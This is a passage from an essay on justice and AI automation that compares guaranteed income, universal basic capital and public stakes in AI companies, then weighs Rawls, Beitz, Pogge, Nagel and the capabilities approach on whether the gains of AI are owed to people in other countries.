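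A large trial gives some idea of how people respond to cash payments while there are still jobs. From 2020 to 2023, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, but the $12,000 a year they received far outweighed this loss.

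The trial did not test the taxes that a national program would need, and people may respond differently to a permanent income. Growiec and colleagues report that other experiments also generally find small effects on work, but no country has adopted a permanent UBI. In a heavily automated economy, owners moving their capital abroad would be a bigger worry than people working less.

Cash also does not provide every primary good. Rawls thought that a lack of meaningful work damages self-respect, and he wanted the government to act as employer of last resort. A UBI does not provide jobs, although a job that everyone knows a machine could do better might not do much for self-respect either. A UBI also would not stop a small group of owners from dominating politics, which was one of Rawls's reasons for wanting to spread ownership.

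### Shares in the machines

Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism even when its benefits were generous. He objected that it gives political power to a few owners, leaves children with unequal chances, and risks creating a discouraged underclass that depends on benefits and takes no part in public life. He thought a property-owning democracy could be just. Good education and taxes on inheritances and gifts would let people start out with more equal shares of capital and skills. He thought a form of democratic socialism, with publicly owned firms competing in markets, could also be just.

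Full automation would make the skills half of this program worth much less in the market, so the program would have to rely mostly on capital ownership. One way to spread that ownership is universal basic capital (UBC), which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues compare UBC with taxes that fund a universal basic income (UBI) in three scenarios: AI remains a tool for people, fully automates some essential tasks, or automates all of them.

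Without new policies, inequality rises at first in all three. In the first two it later falls back toward its old level, because human work remains scarce and well paid. In the third it stays high, because nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. The long-run effects of the policies point the same way in every scenario:

| Policy | Inequality in what people own | Inequality in income |
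|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy, land or consumption, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Slightly lower |
| Tax on the use of AI, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A tax on AI use can reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps by more than a tax on capital. It stops helping later because AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks, while chips and robots become the scarce part of the economy.

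These results are about inequality, not how much the poorest people have, and Growiec and colleagues take no position on how much inequality is acceptable. In the fully automated case, someone who owns nothing receives the tax rate multiplied by the average income from capital. Suppose average income is $90,000 with a 50 percent tax but falls to $60,000 with an 80 percent tax because people invest less. That person gets $45,000 under the first tax and $48,000 under the second. If the two taxes differ only in the incomes they produce, the principle requires the second, even though it lowers average income by $30,000 to give the poorest $3,000 more. Harsanyi found this kind of result unfair. Rawls did limit such taxes by requiring each generation to leave the next enough to maintain just institutions.

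UBC might achieve the same payments with less damage to investment. Growiec and colleagues cite work suggesting that it could avoid very high capital taxes. They also cite a proposal to base companies' contributions on their domestic sales, so that companies could not reduce their contributions by moving abroad. They expect UBC to be more durable than a UBI because income from a share in capital rises with profits automatically, while under a UBI the owners would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. But if investors expected the government to keep demanding more shares, they would have the same reason to invest less as if they expected higher taxes.

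Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to buy or sell UBC holdings, because trading would concentrate ownership again. This makes UBC less like the property Rawls had in mind. A share that its owner cannot sell or vote with provides an income but no control over the company. It would help the worst-off financially, but the same few people could go on running the economy. To meet Rawls's concern about political power, citizens would need some say over how the company uses its capital, for instance through a fund that votes on their behalf and answers to them.

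Two American proposals raise these questions in practice. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund, which remains a proposal, would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left the government and the companies to work out where the initial money would come from. A fund with little money would do little for anyone, so nobody can yet say how close the plan comes to satisfying the difference principle.

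Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which Congress has not passed, is more specific about size. It would give the public a 50 percent stake in leading AI companies. At the November offering price, half of Anthropic would be worth about $700 billion, or roughly $2,000 per American, so most of the benefit would have to come from future growth.

One objection is that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If it paid full market price for the shares, the public would gain only if the companies later did better than investors already expected. Supporters could design the measure as a tax that companies pay in stock, but the owners would probably challenge it in court. Another objection is that investors would put less money into new AI companies if they expected to lose half their shares. Whether 50 percent is better for the worst-off than 20 percent depends on how much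 investment would fall, which is an empirical question.

Both proposals also have to choose the right assets. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will eventually flow to the owners of chips and robots, a stake in companies that mainly make AI software could lose much of its value just when displaced workers needed it most. OpenAI's broader fund would be less exposed to this risk.

The Sanders plan would do more to change who controls the industry, provided the public's shares carried votes. But if the president controlled those votes, the plan would move power from a few owners to a few officials. Those officials would also be responsible for regulating companies whose profits the government relied on. A large public stake would therefore need managers whom neither the companies nor the government in power could direct.

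## Is a fair share owed to people in other countries?

OpenAI's proposed fund and Sanders's bill would both benefit Americans, but AI could replace workers anywhere. Including everyone would make each person's share much smaller. The $488 billion in the Windfall Clause's 2060 example comes to about $49 for each person in the world, but about $1,340 each if only the roughly 365 million Americans expected by then shared it. Nearly 700 million people now live in extreme poverty, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). If all the money went to that many people, each would get about $700.

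### Rawls's limited duty

Rawls thought the difference principle applies only within a country. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he used the original position a second time, with representatives of whole peoples (roughly, nations with their own governments) instead of individuals. The representatives do not know how large or rich their people is. Rawls argued that they would accept eight principles, none of which limits inequality between countries. Most of the principles are familiar from international law, such as keeping treaties, fighting only in self-defense and honoring human rights.

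The last is a duty of assistance to "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to run just or decent institutions. (Decent institutions need not be democratic, but they respect human rights and consult the population.) The duty ends once a society can sustain such institutions, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls also doubted that money alone would do much good. He thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on how industrious its people are, and pointed out that Japan had done well with few natural resources while Argentina had struggled with many.

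Rawls defended the cutoff with an example of two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One saves more and industrializes, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. A global principle without a cutoff would tax the first country to pay the second for as long as the gap lasted. He found this unacceptable because both peoples had chosen freely.

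Suppose two countries both satisfy Rawls's principles at home, but the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. A transfer could help the poorer group without making either country unjust. Rawls wrote that the Law of Peoples is indifferent between making the transfer and not making it.

The example of the two countries is less convincing for people born later. A child in the pastoral country did not choose to forgo industry, and within a single country Rawls did not want children's opportunities to depend on their parents' class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) also points out that, because Rawls counted some undemocratic countries as decent, people could become poor through policies they had no say in.

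### The case for a global principle

The political theorist Charles Beitz gave two arguments for sharing across borders in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), one of which is about natural resources. Even if countries never traded, some would have oil and fertile land and others would have little, and nobody did anything to deserve the resources in their country. Beitz concluded that resource-poor societies should get enough to support just institutions and protect human rights. Rawls replied that political culture matters more than resources to how a country fares, so the arbitrary distribution of resources "causes no difficulty".

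Beitz's other argument is that modern trade and investment have joined countries into one system of cooperation. He concluded that the people in the original position should not know their nationality, and that they would choose a difference principle for the whole world. The philosopher Brian Barry objected that trade alone does not create this kind of cooperation. Prehistoric Europeans exchanged pottery and weapons over long distances, but nobody thinks they and their trading partners formed a single cooperative enterprise.

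The philosopher Thomas Pogge based his argument on accidents of birth rather than on trade. *Realizing Rawls* (1989) treated nationality as one such accident, like race or class, and concluded that global institutions should do as much as possible for the world's worst-off. Rawls later defended national borders by comparing them to the borders between American states, which are also accidents of history. Pogge replied in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994) that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, but being born in Mexico rather than the United States matters a great deal. Justifying borders does not show that they should affect people's life prospects this much.

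Pogge proposed a global tax on natural resources, which he later called the Global Resources Dividend. Each country would control its own resources but pay a tax on what it extracted, and the tax could also cover pollution. Saudi Arabia could leave its oil in the ground and pay nothing. If it pumped the oil, buyers in Japan would bear part of the tax through higher prices. The money would give the world's poor access to education, health care, and land or jobs, and a government that diverted it could lose its payments. Pogge compared humanity's claim on the planet to a minority stake in a company, which pays an income but gives no control. He thought even Nozick might accept the tax as compensation to people who are excluded from using those resources.

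Pogge (2016), in *Eine globale Rohstoffdividende*, considers a dividend of 1 percent of world output. In the Windfall Clause's 2060 example, that would be $2.68 trillion a year, more than five times what the company gives away.

Thomas Pogge's later case for reform does not depend on the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) summarizes his argument that rich countries have a duty to change the rules they impose on the poor, because those rules foreseeably and avoidably cause great harm. For example, other countries let whoever holds power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name, which makes seizing power more profitable and leaves citizens with the debts. The argument should appeal even to people who care little about equality, because almost everyone accepts a duty not to harm others. It is weakest on causation, since the philosophers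 Alan Patten and Mathias Risse question whether anyone can say that the rules cause poverty without first saying what they are comparing them with.

Pogge also criticized how Rawls set up his second original position. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* points out that *The Law of Peoples* gives representatives only to societies that already have just or decent institutions. Burdened societies have none, although they may have the most to gain from better international rules.

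### Does equality require a shared state?

Thomas Nagel defended a stricter limit than Rawls's in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that citizens owe each other economic justice because their state forces its laws on them and does so in their name, which makes them share responsibility for those laws. Since no institution has this relationship with the whole world, Nagel concluded that people owe foreigners humanitarian help, such as saving them from starvation, but not a fair share of income.

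Freeman reaches a less extreme conclusion, because he keeps Rawls's duty of assistance. He argues that a modern economy depends on one legal system that defines and updates property, contract and commercial law, and that no comparable system exists for the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Canadian whose economic life is closely tied to the United States. She still cannot vote in American elections, and Canadian law governs her dealings.

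Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that some international bodies have this kind of power too. A country can formally leave the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it would lose access to the markets it depends on, so in practice its citizens have to live under the WTO's rules. This is a good answer to the claim that only states coerce people, but it does not establish a global difference principle. Cohen and Sabel themselves argue only for a weaker duty of "inclusion". If the WTO forces a harmful policy on a poor country, the obvious remedy is for it to stop forcing that policy, which would still leave large differences in income.

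Nagel's condition that the coercion must be in people's own name implies that a government that imposes rules on foreigners without claiming to speak for them would owe them less than it owes its citizens, even if the rules affected both groups equally. That seems to reward governments for ignoring the foreigners their rules affect.

### A country that loses its exports

A hypothetical poor democracy has ten million people, honest courts and an average income of $4,000 a year. A fifth of the country's income, $8 billion, comes from call centers, bookkeeping and routine programming for foreign clients. Then AI systems owned by foreign companies take over all of this work. Average income falls to $3,200 until people find something else to sell.

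Dennis and colleagues warn that AI could erode the advantage many poorer countries have in labor-intensive work. A rich country could tax its AI companies to compensate its own displaced workers. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* that countries that miss out on the gains do not have this option.

| View | What richer countries owe | Facts that matter most |
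|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Help if the country can no longer sustain its institutions | Public revenue, political stability, monopolies in trade |
| Beitz | Global rules that do the most for the world's worst-off | Location of minerals, extent of trade, feasible taxes |
| Pogge | Reform of harmful rules, and a resource dividend | Patents, chip export controls, mineral extraction |
| Nagel | Humanitarian aid | Whether people face hunger or similar dangers |

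On Rawls's view, the loss of $8 billion does not by itself create a claim, because a country whose courts and schools keep working is not burdened. But his reasons for the cutoff fit this case badly. The country trained its people and sold what others wanted to buy, rather than choosing a leisurely life. Industriousness also explains less of a country's wealth once machines do the work. Rawls's defenders can reply that the duty of assistance depends on whether institutions function, not on who is to blame for poverty. This reply is consistent, but it means the story of the two countries no longer helps to justify the gap.

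Rawls's views on trade might give the country a better claim. He wanted unjustified effects of international economic organizations corrected, and he assumed that large, rich countries would not monopolize markets or form cartels. That assumption would be false if a few companies controlled the best AI and their governments used trade rules to protect them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips. The country could object on Rawls's terms if such restrictions kept it from building its own AI services, but not if chips were merely expensive.

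Beitz's argument from resources would help only a little, because the minerals in a chip are natural resources but the chip's design and the factory that made it are not. His argument from trade depends on economic cooperation, and AI has just ended much of this country's cooperation with its customers. The duty could therefore shrink when people most need help. Beitz's defenders could answer that the country still buys foreign AI and follows the same patent and trade rules. They could add that its workers helped create the product, if recordings of their calls trained the systems that replaced them.

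Simon Caney avoids this difficulty by denying that equality depends on cooperation. He imagines two societies, one rich and one poor, that know of each other but have no contact, and sees no reason why someone should have more just for being born in the rich one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the world were perfectly just and Atlantis then rose from the sea, with inhabitants who each owned a few diamonds, it would seem strange to say that the discovery of these richer people had made the world unjust.

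Even a global difference principle might not direct much money to the country's former clerks. Many of them would still be better off than the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, who would come first. The same is true of displaced workers in the United States, even though they may be among the least advantaged Americans.

On Pogge's later view, a country that lost customers to a cheaper competitor would probably not have been harmed, but rules that kept it from recovering might count as a harm. Sahebi and Formosa suggest applying his approach to AI regulation, because the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write rules that other countries have to accept. Pogge's resource dividend would apply to only part of the income from AI. It could tax the cobalt in a data center's batteries and the pollution from its power supply, but data and software do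 not use up natural resources in the same way. A tax on AI profits would need a different justification, such as Pogge's claim that shared global institutions produce unjust inequality.

Nagel would see no injustice in the fall from $4,000 to $3,200, although he would want other countries to help anyone who went hungry. Automation does little to weaken his argument, because replacing a country's workers does not create a shared state. People who want to extend the difference principle abroad must therefore reject his claim about coercion, however large the gains from AI become.

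### Capabilities instead of income

Sahebi and Formosa prefer the capabilities approach, which asks what people are able to do and be. It comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. On this approach, justice requires that everyone reach a threshold level of each. Sen looks beyond income and primary goods because people differ in how well they can turn resources into a good life. For example, a free AI tutor is of little use to a student whose language it handles badly.

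This approach covers harms that a comparison of incomes can miss. Sahebi and Formosa describe dangerous cobalt mines and low-paid data workers who label traumatic material. They propose assessing how AI systems affect capabilities before companies deploy the systems in areas such as health care and employment. They also want strict rules on resource extraction, global standards for pay and safety, and international programs to spread the benefits of AI.

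The case for labor standards is strong, and the other views give no good reason to oppose them. But Sahebi and Formosa concede that it is hard to say where each threshold lies. Like Rawls's cutoff, a threshold also leaves open how to divide the gains once everyone has reached it. In the export case, the former clerks would have a claim if unemployment pushed them below a threshold, but not simply because foreign shareholders had become much richer. Sahebi and Formosa regard other theories of global justice as complementary, which is sensible given this gap.

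### Sharing chips, access or money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Supporters of sharing may want to promote economic growth, give poorer countries more control over their technology, or win allies.

Sharing resources means providing chips, data, training and technical knowledge. This is closest to Rawls's duty of assistance, since he expected skills and advice to do more than money, and the help can end once a country can manage by itself. But he wanted to build just institutions rather than competitive AI industries, and the country in the example already has just institutions. Chips are also of limited use without engineers and reliable electricity. Spreading the means to build powerful AI could also help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

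Access to AI is easier to share, and the market already provides some of it. Most countries can use free versions of leading systems or download open models. At January 2025 prices, however, a $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet. Cheaper access fits the capabilities approach well, provided the systems work in local languages, but it would not bring back the customers the clerks lost.

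Giving money fits Beitz's and Pogge's views best, because recipients could use it for whatever they lacked most. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or set up an international fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. The main obstacle is political. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the long-standing United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

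Governments that share AI to win allies expect something in return, and a poor country that depends on foreign AI has little power to refuse their terms. Pogge wanted payments to the global poor to be an entitlement, with no political favors in return. Safety conditions are easier to defend than political ones, because preventing the spread of dangerous systems protects the recipients too.

Governments had committed little by early 2025. The United States had pledged $100 million to expand access to AI and build skills in developing countries, about 14 cents for each person in extreme poverty. China had made "shared benefits" a principle of its AI diplomacy, and the United Nations had agreed to hold a global dialogue on AI governance. By late 2026, no international tax or fund gave people in poor countries a right to part of the profits from AI. Anthropic's new fund could send money abroad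 but is not required to.

### Letting the world invest

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, under government regulation. People and governments anywhere could buy shares in these companies on the stock market. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Bostrom says he is not very confident in this view, but he thinks the plan is more realistic than a new international organization.

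Bostrom argues that it would also be fairer than an AGI project run by the US government. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned everything in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

Someone with no savings would own nothing under either plan, so comparing the two is little help in judging how the worst-off would fare. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. He also expects taxes on profits and dividends to spread some of the gains. But a promise not to impose punitive special taxes could rule out measures the difference principle requires, depending on which taxes count as punitive.

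The plan fits best with Rawls's picture of independent peoples who each decide how much to save and invest. A country that bought shares early would have some insurance, since the shares should rise in value as AI took over its work, but few poor countries could buy enough. At a 5 percent return, the country in the example would need $160 billion in shares to replace its lost exports, or four times its population's annual income before the loss.
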